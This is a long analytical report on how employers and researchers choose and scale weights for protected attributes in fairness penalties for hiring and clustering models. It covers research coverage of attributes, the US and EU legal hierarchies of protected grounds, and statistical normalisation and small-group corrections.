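Researchers often give more weight to the attributes that are labelled in available datasets. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from ten years of leading conferences. Gender appears in 151 of them, and 58 study gender bias alone. The most common reason researchers give for studying gender is that large datasets with gender labels exist. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 164 papers, found a similar ranking of attributes in software engineering research. It attributes the popularity of gender, race and age to the standard datasets, which include these attributes in a form that is easy to manipulate.

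| Attribute | Software engineering papers (Soremekun and colleagues) | AI papers, out of 189 (Ghosh and Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24 | 151 (80%) |
| Race (with ethnicity in the second survey) | 21 | 57 (30%) |
| Age | 15 | 39 (21%) |
| Religion | 2 | 36 (19%) |
| Country or nationality | 6 | 25 (13%) |
| Disability | none listed | no figure |
| Sexual orientation | none listed | no figure |

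Some researchers do work on the attributes that lack figures, since Ghosh and Wilson quote papers on disability. But the table does not match the order Abraham and colleagues proposed. Sexual orientation, which they consider more visible, has no figure in either survey, while nationality, which is close to their example of a less visible attribute, has 25 papers in the newer one. Researchers seem to choose attributes based more on the available data than on public attention.

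Recent work has much the same focus. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares methods on six tasks, each concerning sex, race or age. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also tests its method on these three attributes.

The datasets cover fewer attributes than the law protects. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compared 36 datasets used in 142 papers with eight legal sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and US lending law. All eight sources protect religion, but no dataset included religion, belief or opinion. Three datasets included disability or health, but no experiment treated either as a protected attribute. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices. The newer collection of 44 datasets, from 2025, includes several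 recommended selections for testing methods. These selections mostly use race, sex and age, and none uses religion, disability or sexual orientation.

Researchers also ignore attributes that are in their data. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses test sentences covering 13 kinds of personal characteristics, but tests only gender and race. Occasionally researchers study an attribute that is missing from their data. Of 22 papers that used a popular German credit dataset, 10 reported extracting the applicants' sex from a column that, according to Simson, Fabris and Kern, does not contain enough information to determine it.

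A designer who picks a method because it did well in these tests knows little about how it performs on religion or disability. If they also copy the attribute list from the tests, they give religion and disability a weight of zero.

### Why religion, sexual orientation and disability are often missing

Privacy law is part of the explanation, because the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the use of data on religion and health. But it also restricts data on racial origin, and race is the second most studied attribute in both surveys. Race is probably studied more than religion and health largely because nearly 60% of the datasets in the 2025 collection come from the United States. US law requires mortgage lenders to report data for detecting discrimination, and the resulting dataset includes applicants' race and sex but not their religion.

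Simson, Fabris and Kern add that collecting data on religion depends on political will, and that many censuses do not ask about it. They consider the argument that research on race partly makes up for this, because religious communities often share an ethnic background. This argument fails for many Muslims in the United States, because official statistics long counted Middle Eastern and North African people as white. A model could discriminate heavily against this group, which faced the largest penalty in the hiring experiments, and still show only a small gap between white and non-white applicants.

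Sexual orientation is missing partly because recording it can be dangerous. Wang notes that gay people face persecution in some countries, so collecting more data is not always the right solution. Where a leak could lead to arrest or violence, a weight of zero may be the right choice, but a designer who chooses it should not present the result as evidence that the model treats gay applicants fairly.

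Discrimination against disabled people is hard to measure partly because disability includes conditions as different as blindness, epilepsy and depression. A hiring model may treat people with these conditions quite differently, and a single disability gap can hide those differences. Simson, Fabris and Kern suspect that researchers chose other attributes because this variety is hard to handle. US law also strictly limits what employers may ask about disabilities.

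### A hidden disability in hiring

An applicant with epilepsy might have an unexplained two-year gap in employment on their résumé from the time doctors spent trying to control their seizures.

If the employer weights attributes by how visible they are, epilepsy gets a low weight. That makes some sense for human recruiters, who cannot hold a condition against a candidate unless they suspect it. But the model can lower the score because of the employment break, even without any concept of epilepsy. Later stages of recruitment may reveal more about the condition. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a "disclosure paradox" in recruitment tools that adapt to candidates or analyze voice and gaze. These tools can make applying easier for disabled people, but they can also penalize unusual speech or eye movements, or press candidates to reveal a condition.

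Public attention would not raise the weight much either. The applicant does not know why the model gave a low score, and other people with epilepsy who received the same letter do not know about each other. Yet the hiring experiments suggest that discrimination can be serious once employers know of a hidden condition, because the penalty for disclosing a mental disorder was nearly as large as that for Black applicants. An employer could reasonably conclude that hidden disabilities deserve about as much weight as race.

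The available data would make that weight nearly useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a hidden disability, and that the model selects 30 of them and 450 of the other 900, a true gap of 20 percentage points. Only 20 of the 100 disclose their disability on a voluntary form, and the employer counts everyone else as not disabled. If those 20 are typical, the model selects 6 of them, and the measured gap is 18 points with a margin of error of about 20, so the employer cannot rule out chance. If people with strong, unbroken careers are more willing to disclose, the model might select 9 of the 20. The measured gap is then only 3 points, and closing it may do nothing for the other 80.

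Collecting more answers would help, but applicants have good reason not to give them. Wang and colleagues note that some people who apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex withhold even their gender because they fear discrimination.

The employer can instead test the career break directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* scores a candidate, replaces the features that stand in for protected attributes with a common baseline, and scores the candidate again. The employer could likewise replace the break with two years of ordinary employment. If the score rises from 0.46 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the applicant missed an interview because of the break alone. Applicants don't have to disclose anything for this test. If career breaks don't predict how well people do the job, the employer can remove them from the inputs, which would also help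 parents and carers. The test cannot measure how many disabled applicants the model rejects, and it covers only the features that someone thinks to change.

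## What the law ranks and what it allows

Neither the record of discrimination nor its visibility gives a stable order of attributes, and the law is also a poor guide to how to weight them. Courts and legislators protect people more strongly on some grounds than on others, but they made these rankings for other purposes. The law matters more for deciding whether an employer may use weights based on protected attributes at all.

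### Levels of scrutiny in US constitutional law

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids US states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Almost every law treats some people differently from others, so courts examine the state's reasons, more strictly for some attributes than for others. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to race and national origin, the state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to sex, the rule must be substantially related to an important objective. For age, disability and most other attributes, the state needs only a rational basis, which it nearly always has.

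The Supreme Court explained in 1976 why age gets the weakest test. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at 50, and Robert Murgia, an officer in excellent health, challenged the law and lost. Under the opinion, reproduced in vLex's *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia*, a "suspect class" is a group that needs extra protection from majority politics because it labors under special disabilities, has a history of deliberate unequal treatment, or has very little political power. The justices accepted that older people face some discrimination, but found no history comparable to that of race or national origin, and no unique burdens based on stereotypes that misrepresent their abilities. They added that a law about people over 50 draws its line at middle age and does not single out the elderly. Kohn, a legal scholar, traces the general acceptance of age limits in US law largely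 to this decision.

The levels of scrutiny, which a designer could copy by putting race first, sex second and age last, bind governments. Private employers must follow statutes instead. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and separate acts cover age and disability. Congress banned age discrimination in employment in 1967, nine years before *Murgia*, so weak constitutional scrutiny does not make it lawful for an employer to reject people for being old.

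The order also reflects how strictly courts review a government's use of an attribute, not how serious a gap is. Strict scrutiny makes it hard for a government to use race for any purpose, including to help a disadvantaged group. In *City of Richmond v. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required city contractors to subcontract at least 30% of a contract's value to minority-owned firms. A city that gave race the largest weight because race receives strict scrutiny would invite the same scrutiny of its own model.

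### What the Supreme Court left open on transgender status

Courts have not settled which level of scrutiny applies to some attributes. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (June 30, 2026), the Supreme Court upheld two state laws that limit girls' and women's school sports teams to "biological females". The six justices in the majority held that the laws classify by sex and are therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, which they pass because safety and fair competition are important objectives.

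The Court held that the two laws do not classify by transgender status. It noted that a school would do so if it barred all transgender students from a mixed team, and that courts would presumably analyze that case differently. It added that it has never applied heightened scrutiny to such a classification and that several justices think it should not. But it wrote that it "need not definitively resolve whether rational basis review or intermediate scrutiny applies", because the laws would pass either test. Justice Thomas, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, would have chosen rational basis review, reasoning that gender dysphoria is a changeable mental state.

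The ruling therefore does not establish how a designer should rank gender identity. It also leaves employment law unchanged, because the majority described *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender, as irrelevant to sports and did not narrow it. An employer that cited the sports ruling to justify giving gender identity a weight of zero would be as exposed to a Title VII claim as before.

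### The European Union's pyramid of grounds

EU law has a more explicit ranking, which lawyers often picture as a pyramid. Howard's *The Case for a Considered Hierarchy of Discrimination Grounds in EU Law* (around 2006) puts race or ethnic origin at the top, with sex just below. Religion, disability and sexual orientation come lower, and age is at the bottom. Xenidis (2017) writes that the reforms of the 2000s "instilled hierarchy within equality". The ranking comes from where each ban applies and how many exceptions it has. Every ground has an exception for genuine job requirements, so the table lists only other exceptions.

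| Ground | Where EU law bans discrimination | Notable further exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services, housing | None |
| Sex | Work, goods and services, but not education, media or advertising | States may justify some unequal treatment in goods and services |
| Religion or belief | Work | Religious organizations may consider an applicant's religion |
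| Sexual orientation | Work | General clause on public security, order and others' rights |
| Disability | Work | The same clause, and states may exempt the armed forces |
| Age | Work | The same as for disability, plus any legitimate employment policy pursued by proportionate means |

The same general clause applies to religion. For the employer in the running example, most of the pyramid disappears, because EU law bans discrimination in hiring on all six grounds. But when a bank scores loan applicants, EU law bans discrimination by race or sex but not by age or religion, although national law may ban those too.

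Legislators have removed part of this hierarchy since Howard wrote. EU law used to require an equality body, a public office that helps victims of discrimination, only for race and sex. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), two directives adopted in 2024 extended the requirement to the other four grounds in employment, with a deadline of June 2026.

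The larger reform has been stuck since 2008, when the Commission proposed banning discrimination on those four grounds outside work as well. Every member state must agree, and in June 2025 Italy, Germany and the Czech Republic still refused (Agence Europe, *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive*). The Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but it kept it on the table (Council of the EU, 2025). When the Commission reviewed the existing directives in July 2026, they still covered some grounds more broadly than others.

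### Howard's case for a considered ranking

Howard attributes the pyramid to political pragmatism. Governments had to agree unanimously, and in 2000 they agreed most readily about race. The far-right Freedom Party had just entered Austria's government, and other governments wanted to show that they opposed racism. They also wanted strong rules in place before countries with poor records on the treatment of Roma joined the EU. Campaigners had lobbied for a race law since the mid-1980s, while lobbying on the other grounds was weaker. Insurers and media companies also lobbied, and won exceptions to the rules on sex that the Commission had not proposed.

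A designer who copied the EU order would therefore be copying a ranking shaped by the politics of one year. Howard would still allow different levels of protection, but on a basis borrowed from the European Court of Human Rights, which demands "very weighty reasons" for unequal treatment on grounds it regards as suspect. Its judges consider whether European states agree that the ground is unacceptable, whether the characteristic is irrelevant to the decision, and how closely the right at stake is tied to human dignity or democratic politics.

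On this approach, Howard would treat race, sex, religion and sexual orientation as suspect, but not disability or age, which can affect someone's ability to do a job. Howard still wants the exceptions for disability and age to be narrower, and wants both to be protected outside work.

This ranking at least has reasons that readers can examine, but one of them, Howard's account of the Strasbourg court's position on disability, is out of date. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the court required very weighty reasons for restricting the rights of people with mental disabilities. The ranking also works badly when grounds overlap. Howard acknowledges that religion is hard to separate from ethnic origin, and that unequal protection causes problems when someone faces discrimination on two grounds at once.

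### Whether age belongs at the bottom

Howard's argument about ability supports allowing more exceptions for age, but it does not show that unjustified age discrimination is less serious. A removals firm may need people who can lift 40 kilograms, and fewer 60-year-olds than 30-year-olds can. Some of the age gap in its hiring is then legitimate. But rejecting a 60-year-old who can lift the weight is as wrong as rejecting a woman who can.

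A fairness penalty can account for this through the choice of gap. The true-positive-rate gap compares only applicants who would do the job well, so it leaves out the difference between age groups in how many applicants can do the lifting. A designer who uses that gap and trusts the labels behind it has no reason to lower the weight on age as well, because that would adjust for the same difference twice.

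The reasoning in *Murgia* is also weaker than it once looked. In the hiring experiments described earlier, the corrected penalty was 27% for older applicants and 17% for Black applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that older people suffer little from inaccurate stereotypes. *The Constitutionality of Mandatory Retirement for Nonphysical Government Employment* criticizes the Supreme Court for rejecting classifications by race and gender but not responding to age discrimination.

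Defenders of a lower rank for age can reply that everyone who lives long enough is both young and old, so advantages and disadvantages even out over a lifetime, and that older voters have plenty of political power. The first reply fails for people who never had the advantages, such as a woman whom employers turned away at 28 because she might have children and at 58 because of her age. Older voters' political power has protected pensions better than it has protected job applicants.

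European judges have been stricter about age than its place in the pyramid suggests. In a case much like Murgia's, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Italian rule that barred anyone over 30 from being recruited as a police commissioner. It held that the limit would be unlawful if the work did not require particular physical capacities, and that even if it did, a fitness test might be less burdensome. The European Commission reports that more of the Court's rulings on the employment directive concern age than any other ground.

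The Court has also weighed one protected ground against another, in a case about a 28-year-old disabled person in Germany who wanted a personal assistant aged between 18 and 30. The judges held that the law could allow this preference if necessary to protect the person's rights, because such an assistant is involved in every part of daily life. Disability took priority over age in this case because of what the job involved, and nothing in the ruling suggests that it should count for more in hiring accountants, for example.

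### What New York City makes auditors measure

A designer might look to rules written for hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, this "impact ratio" is 0.98 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants. The audit has to cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so it omits age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The rules also let the auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants in the example (1.6%), as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate.

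The categories on this list come from a federal form on which larger employers already report the sex and race of their workforce, not from a judgment about which discrimination matters most. New York City's human rights law forbids discrimination on all the omitted grounds. The audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it may face liability under other laws.

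Enforcement has been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The audit law still gives designers a minimum list of gaps to measure, but it includes no guidance on weights.

### Using an attribute in training and using it in a decision

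US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes more members of one group, without a sufficient job-related reason. Fairness penalties reduce the risk of disparate impact, but they use protected attributes to do it, which may itself be disparate treatment.

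If the employer set the interview threshold at 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women, a man and a woman who both scored 0.47 would get different answers purely because of sex. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Using sex as a model input is little better legally, even if it barely changes the score. As Justice Gorsuch explained in a concurrence to the Supreme Court's sports ruling, sex need not be the only cause of a decision for Title VII to apply.

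Now suppose the employer uses sex only to compute the penalty during training. The finished model isn't given an applicant's sex, so identical résumés get identical scores. The penalty does change how the model weights qualifications, and the model might give less credit for an unbroken career. A man might lose an interview because his score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, but a woman with the same résumé would also score 0.48.

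The man can still object that the employer redesigned the model with the sex of applicants in mind. The best answer comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful because the city had no strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model before anyone applies is similar to designing a test, while changing a ranking after the scores are in is closer to what New Haven did.

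The comparison isn't perfect, because the justices had in mind a fairer test, and a court might see a loss function that drives the race gap toward zero as closer to a quota. The penalty can also push the model to reward clues to a person's sex that have nothing to do with the job, such as membership of a women's sports club. This in effect reintroduces sex into the decision, and an employer that finds its model doing it should remove those inputs.

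The table ranks common designs from the least to the most risky under federal law when the attribute is race or sex.

| Design | Why the risk differs |
|---|---|
| Measure the gaps but train for accuracy alone | Nobody's score depends on group data, but a large gap may remain |
| Penalize the absolute gap during training | One standard for all applicants, and *Ricci* offers some support |
| Penalize only gaps that disadvantage one named group | The employer has chosen in advance who may benefit |
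| Use race or sex as an input when scoring | Two identical résumés can get different scores |
| Use separate thresholds or adjust scores by group | Congress has expressly banned it |

The law treats age and disability quite differently. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age law does not stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones, and people without disabilities cannot sue under federal disability law because an employer favored disabled people. A penalty that protects only older applicants is therefore much safer legally than one that protects only women, although New York and some other states also protect younger adults. Designers thus have the most freedom to help groups defined by the attributes with the weakest constitutional protection.

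### Recent US rulings and federal policy

The risk of a disparate-treatment claim over race or sex has grown. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended the use of race as a favorable factor in university admissions. That ruling does not govern private hiring, but opponents of race-conscious hiring rely on its reasoning. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a unanimous Court held that members of majority groups need no additional evidence to bring a Title VII claim. The man in the example above would therefore face the same requirements as a woman.

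Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, as they have against Workday under the separate age discrimination law. The federal government is now less likely to challenge an employer over a racial gap in hiring and more likely to challenge how the employer closes it, but applicants can sue over either.

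No federal statute requires the attribute weights to be equal, but the reason for a larger weight matters. In cases about government programs, courts have repeatedly rejected society's general history of discrimination as a justification for racial preferences. A memo that assigns race half the weight because of slavery and segregation would help a plaintiff argue that the employer meant to favor one race. If the memo instead gives evidence that supervisors at this company underrated Black employees, it describes a problem that employers are expected to fix. Applying the weight to the absolute gap is safer still, because it then protects whichever group is behind.

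### Sensitive data and correction in the EU

In the EU, an employer first has to establish that it may use the data. The GDPR restricts "special categories" of data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore measure its age gap much more easily than its race gap, which partly reverses the law's ranking of protected attributes.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk and allows the provider of a high-risk system to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A penalty on the race gap fits this purpose, but an employer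 that retrains its model every year has to justify the data each time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems, so the conditions depend on which version of the Act is in force when the employer trains its model.

A correction can be unlawful even when the law permits processing the data it needs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) that a public employer could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed an individual man's circumstances to outweigh the preference. In 2011 it struck down the exception that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women. These rulings concern the use of sex in the decision itself. They don't rule out a penalty that uses sex only in training, but they are a strong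 argument against a model that automatically adds points for being a woman.

### A low weight does not lower the duty

The attribute weights an employer chooses do not bind applicants. Suppose the employer gives race a weight of 0.6, sex 0.3 and age 0.1, and the new model cuts the race gap from 8 points to 3 but raises the age gap from 6 to 12. A 58-year-old who sues over age need not mention race, and the employer cannot defend the age gap by pointing to the smaller race gap. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court did not allow an employer to excuse a test that excluded too many Black candidates by showing that it had promoted enough of them in the end, and progress on a different attribute is an even weaker excuse.

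An employer's legal duty varies by attribute, regardless of the weights the employer chooses. Two federal appeals courts, whose territory includes Illinois, Florida and Georgia, have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, but a federal judge in California let such a claim proceed in the Workday case. An employer that hires in both Chicago and San Francisco therefore has to meet the stricter standard in at least one of them.

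Employers have some legal duties that no weight on the disability gap can satisfy. In both the US and the EU, they must make reasonable accommodation for a disabled person by adapting the job or the application process, unless the burden would be excessive. In an Estonian case about a prison officer with impaired hearing, the EU's Court of Justice stressed that the employer would have to explore a hearing aid, exemption from some tasks or a transfer. In 2025 the same Court held that EU law also protects workers who care for a disabled child against indirect discrimination. If the hiring model marks down career breaks, such a parent may have a claim even though the employer's records list them as not disabled, and even if the measured disability gap is zero.

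## Making the gaps comparable before weighting them

Attribute weights set how much of one gap can be traded for another, so the gaps need a common scale before they are weighted. If the employer gives age a weight of 2 and sex a weight of 1, it accepts up to two units of extra sex gap in return for removing one unit of age gap. This policy is clear when both gaps are measured in percentage points of selection rate. But if the employer measures the age gap as the difference in average age, in years, between selected and rejected applicants, and the sex gap as a difference between two shares, the same weights make one year of age gap count as much as a sex gap of 200 percentage points, twice the largest gap possible.

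The influence an attribute really has on training is its effective weight. It depends on the scale of the gap, the sizes of the groups and the current size of the gap, as well as on the chosen number. A designer can catch most mismatches before training in four steps:

1. Choose one measure of the gap and use it for every attribute where possible.
2. Normalize the gaps, which means converting them to a common scale.
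3. Compute each attribute's share of the penalty at the start, with equal weights.
4. Apply the chosen weights and compute the shares again.

In model A from the earlier example, the sex, race and age gaps are 1.0, 8.1 and 6.0 points. With equal weights, race makes up 54% of the penalty, age 40% and sex 7%. Giving race half of the total weight, and splitting the rest equally between sex and age, raises race's share to 70%. If the penalty squares the gaps, race makes up 64% and sex only 1% even when the employer weights all three equally.

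Each attribute's share of the starting penalty helps to find errors of scale, but it is a poor basis for choosing weights, because a share is often small only because the gap is small. To make race half of the starting penalty and age and sex a quarter each, the employer would need weights of 0.17 for race, 0.12 for age and 0.71 for sex. It would then accept 4 more points of race gap to remove a 1-point sex gap.

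### Numeric attributes and their units

Abraham and colleagues extend FairKM, their clustering method, to numeric attributes by squaring the difference between a cluster's average and the dataset's average. They add the result to the terms for the other attributes without adjusting the units. A 5-year difference in average age therefore contributes 25 if the records give age in years, but 0.25 if they give it in decades. A cluster with 20 percentage points too many women contributes 0.04. Age counts about 6 times as much as sex when it is recorded in decades and 625 times as much when it is recorded in years, in which case doubling the weight on sex would hardly matter. The problem did not affect their experiments, where every protected attribute is categorical.

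The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the attribute's standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread. If ages have a standard deviation of 12.5 years, the 5-year difference becomes 0.4. With equal numbers of women and men, the standard deviation for sex is 0.5, so the 20-point difference also becomes 0.4 and the two count equally. But for a group that makes up 10% of the people, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the same 20-point difference becomes 0.67 and counts almost three times as much once squared. Extra influence for small groups may be welcome, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

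Averages can also hide a gap altogether. A cluster split evenly between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds has the same average age as a cluster of 45-year-olds. For hiring, it is usually simpler to divide age into several bands and compare their selection rates, which have the same units as the sex and race gaps.

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, use one measure for both categorical and numeric attributes. It compares two models that estimate a person's attribute, one from the true outcome alone and the other from the true outcome and the prediction being checked for fairness. If the second model does no better, the prediction adds no information about the attribute and the measure is zero. However, using the same formula does not guarantee comparable values, because the result can depend on how an attribute is recorded. In Xi and Yu's predictions of crime rates for 1,994 US communities,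 the disparity by race before any correction was 0.099 when they recorded only whether a community was mostly white, and 0.205 when they recorded its percentage of Black residents. They also acknowledge that a low value may only mean that the model estimating the attribute is poor.

### Why importance alone gives the wrong weights

Decision analysts use the term "importance weights" for weights that people set by asking how important each criterion sounds. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the UK civil service, treats them as a typical beginner's mistake. Another UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family choosing a car. If all the cars are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice, even though it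 sounds as if it deserves a large weight.

The mistake matters because analysts usually rescale each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. A trivial difference in safety then becomes 100 points, which the large weight multiplies. Suppose an employer's candidate models have sex gaps between 1.0 and 1.2 points and race gaps between 3 and 8. If the employer rescales both gaps from 0 to 1, a 0.2-point difference in the sex gap counts as much as a 5-point difference in the race gap.

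Both guides recommend swing weighting, in which people judge each criterion's change from its worst level to its best instead of the criterion itself. The employer might ask its managers to compare cutting the race gap from 8 percentage points to 3 with cutting the age gap from 6 to 4. If they consider the second change half as valuable, the swing weights are 100 and 50. Dividing each weight by the size of the change gives 20 per percentage point for race and 25 for age. If the loss measures gaps in percentage points, age should have the larger attribute weight, even though the managers valued the reduction in the age gap less.

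When using this method to set fairness penalties, the employer should also consider how large each gap could become, as well as how large it is now. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes local scales, whose limits come from the available options, from global scales, whose limits do not depend on them. A local scale is adequate for comparing cars already on sale. But training creates new machine-learning models, and a gap that is small today can grow if its weight is close to zero.

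### Attributes with many categories

Equal weights on individual terms can produce unequal weights on attributes. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes this effect in an index that weights 166 indicators equally. Although nobody chose that figure, the environment gets 34% of the total weight because 57 of the indicators concern it.

A fairness penalty with one term per group has the same problem. If every group's selection rate is 5 percentage points from the overall rate, the squared terms add up to 0.0175 for seven race groups but 0.0050 for two sexes. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.0025 for both.

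Abraham and colleagues include this correction in FairKM, dividing each attribute's deviation by its number of possible values. They argue that attributes with many values would otherwise dominate, because they add more terms and people in small clusters scatter more widely across many values. But FairKM compares shares of a cluster, not selection rates, and shares must add up to 100%, so extra values cannot keep increasing the total. Chance scatter makes the sum at most twice what it would be for an evenly split attribute with two values.

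Suppose a cluster has 10 percentage points too many women and 10 too few men, and also 10 too many people born in Mexico and 10 too few born in the United States. The squared deviations add up to 0.02 for each attribute. Dividing by the number of groups reduces this to 0.01 for sex and 0.0005 for native country, which has 41 values in the census data. The same distortion then counts about 20 times as much for sex. A designer who compares shares would therefore do better without the division, although it suits selection rates.

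### Small groups and chance

Every measured gap includes some chance variation, and small groups have more of it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a rate p measured on n people, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a true positive rate of 0.4, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.049 for a group with 100 suitable members and 0.0049 for a group with 10,000. A sampling error of 5 percentage points is therefore ordinary in the smaller group, and tripling the weight triples the reward for removing it.

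These errors do not cancel out, because a gap cannot be negative. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) shows that several common measures of disparity are too high on average. It also warns that the excess depends on how analysts divide people into groups, which makes comparisons between attributes unfair. Suppose all groups have the same true rate and each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the highest and lowest measured rates averages about 6 points with two groups and 14 points with seven. An employer that weighted both attributes equally would put most of its effort into race, the attribute with seven groups, even though neither gap is real.

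The workshop report's correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the group rates (the average squared distance from their mean) and sets any negative result to zero. If seven rates have a variance of 0.0040 and standard errors of 0.05, the corrected variance is 0.0015, and the typical difference from the mean falls from 6.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, developed a similar correction that also estimates the remaining uncertainty. When they applied it to a real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

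Other researchers multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, much as the loss in the kidney study does. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, justify this with the example of a group that has one member. If the clustering puts half of all people in each of two clusters, that person is in only one of them, so the group's gap is 1 however good the clustering is. Multiplying by the group's share reduces the gap to one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

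Multiplying each group's gap by its population share prevents one person from dominating the penalty, but it also discounts real gaps in minorities. A group with 1% of the people and a gap of 0.5 counts as much as a group with half the people and a gap of 0.01. Collecting more data does not reduce this discount, whereas the correction for standard errors fades as the data grow. The correction is therefore better when the only concern is that gaps may be due to chance. Multiplying by population share makes sense for a designer who believes that every person, not every group, should count equally.

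Group size also matters for measures that use ratios. In *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026) measure a cluster's balance, the smallest ratio between the numbers of any two groups in it. To normalize, they require every cluster to reach the same fraction of the dataset's balance for each attribute. If a dataset has equal numbers of women and men but one Black person for every ten white people, its balances are 1 and 0.1. A tolerance of 20% then requires every cluster to have balances of at least 0.8 and 0.08, respectively. This is a sensible way to allow for unequal group sizes, but Lee, Jeong and colleagues point out that balance drops to zero whenever a cluster contains nobody from some group. At least one cluster must lack a group that has fewer members than there are clusters.

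### What equal weights did to census data

Abraham and colleagues' 2020 results show that equal weights can have very unequal effects. They used 15,682 records from the 1994 US census, included five protected attributes in the penalty, and set the fairness strength to 1 million so that the penalty and the clustering loss would be similar in size. They ran FairKM from 100 random starting points and compared the average results with ordinary clustering. The deviation in the table is the distance between an attribute's shares in a cluster and its shares in the whole dataset, averaged over clusters, with larger clusters counting for more.

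| Attribute | Possible values | Deviation, ordinary clustering (5 clusters) | Deviation, FairKM (5 clusters) | Change with 5 clusters | Change with 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.0529 | 0.0183 | −65% | −71% |
| Race | 5 | 0.0163 | 0.0066 | −59% | −53% |
| Marital status | 7 | 0.0792 | 0.0539 | −32% | −35% |
| Relationship status | 6 | 0.0711 | 0.0486 | −32% | −38% |
| Native country | 41 | 0.0101 | 0.0113 | +11% | −11% |

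Equal weights produced neither equal reductions nor equal final deviations. With 5 clusters, the final deviation for marital status was eight times as large as for race. The increase for native country is less serious than it looks, because that attribute started with the smallest deviation and finished with the second smallest. The size of the changes also depends on the measure. Measured by the worst cluster instead of the average, the reduction is 55% for gender and only 16% for marital status.

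Abraham and colleagues attribute the weak result for native country to its many values, and suggest that 15 clusters gave the method more flexibility. Dividing the attribute's penalty by 41, its number of values, probably contributed too. Squaring the deviations under ordinary clustering and dividing by the number of values gives a rough estimate of each attribute's share of the starting penalty. Gender accounts for 44%, marital status 28%, relationship status 26% and race 2%. Native country accounts for less than 0.1%, so improving it would barely reduce the total penalty.

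The starting share does not fully explain the improvements, since race had only 2% and still improved by 59%. Race may have benefited from the penalties on the other attributes. When Abraham and colleagues penalized race alone, a related measure of its deviation was slightly higher than when they penalized all five attributes. They suspect the cause is the unusual distribution of race in the data, with 87% of people in one group.

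The 161 physics problems used to test FairKM are a useful comparison because all five of their attributes have just two values (each problem either is or isn't of a given type). The deviations ranged from 0.076 to 0.257 under ordinary clustering and from 0.015 to 0.022 under FairKM. Equal weights can thus produce roughly equal gaps when the attributes share a scale, although one small dataset is weak evidence.

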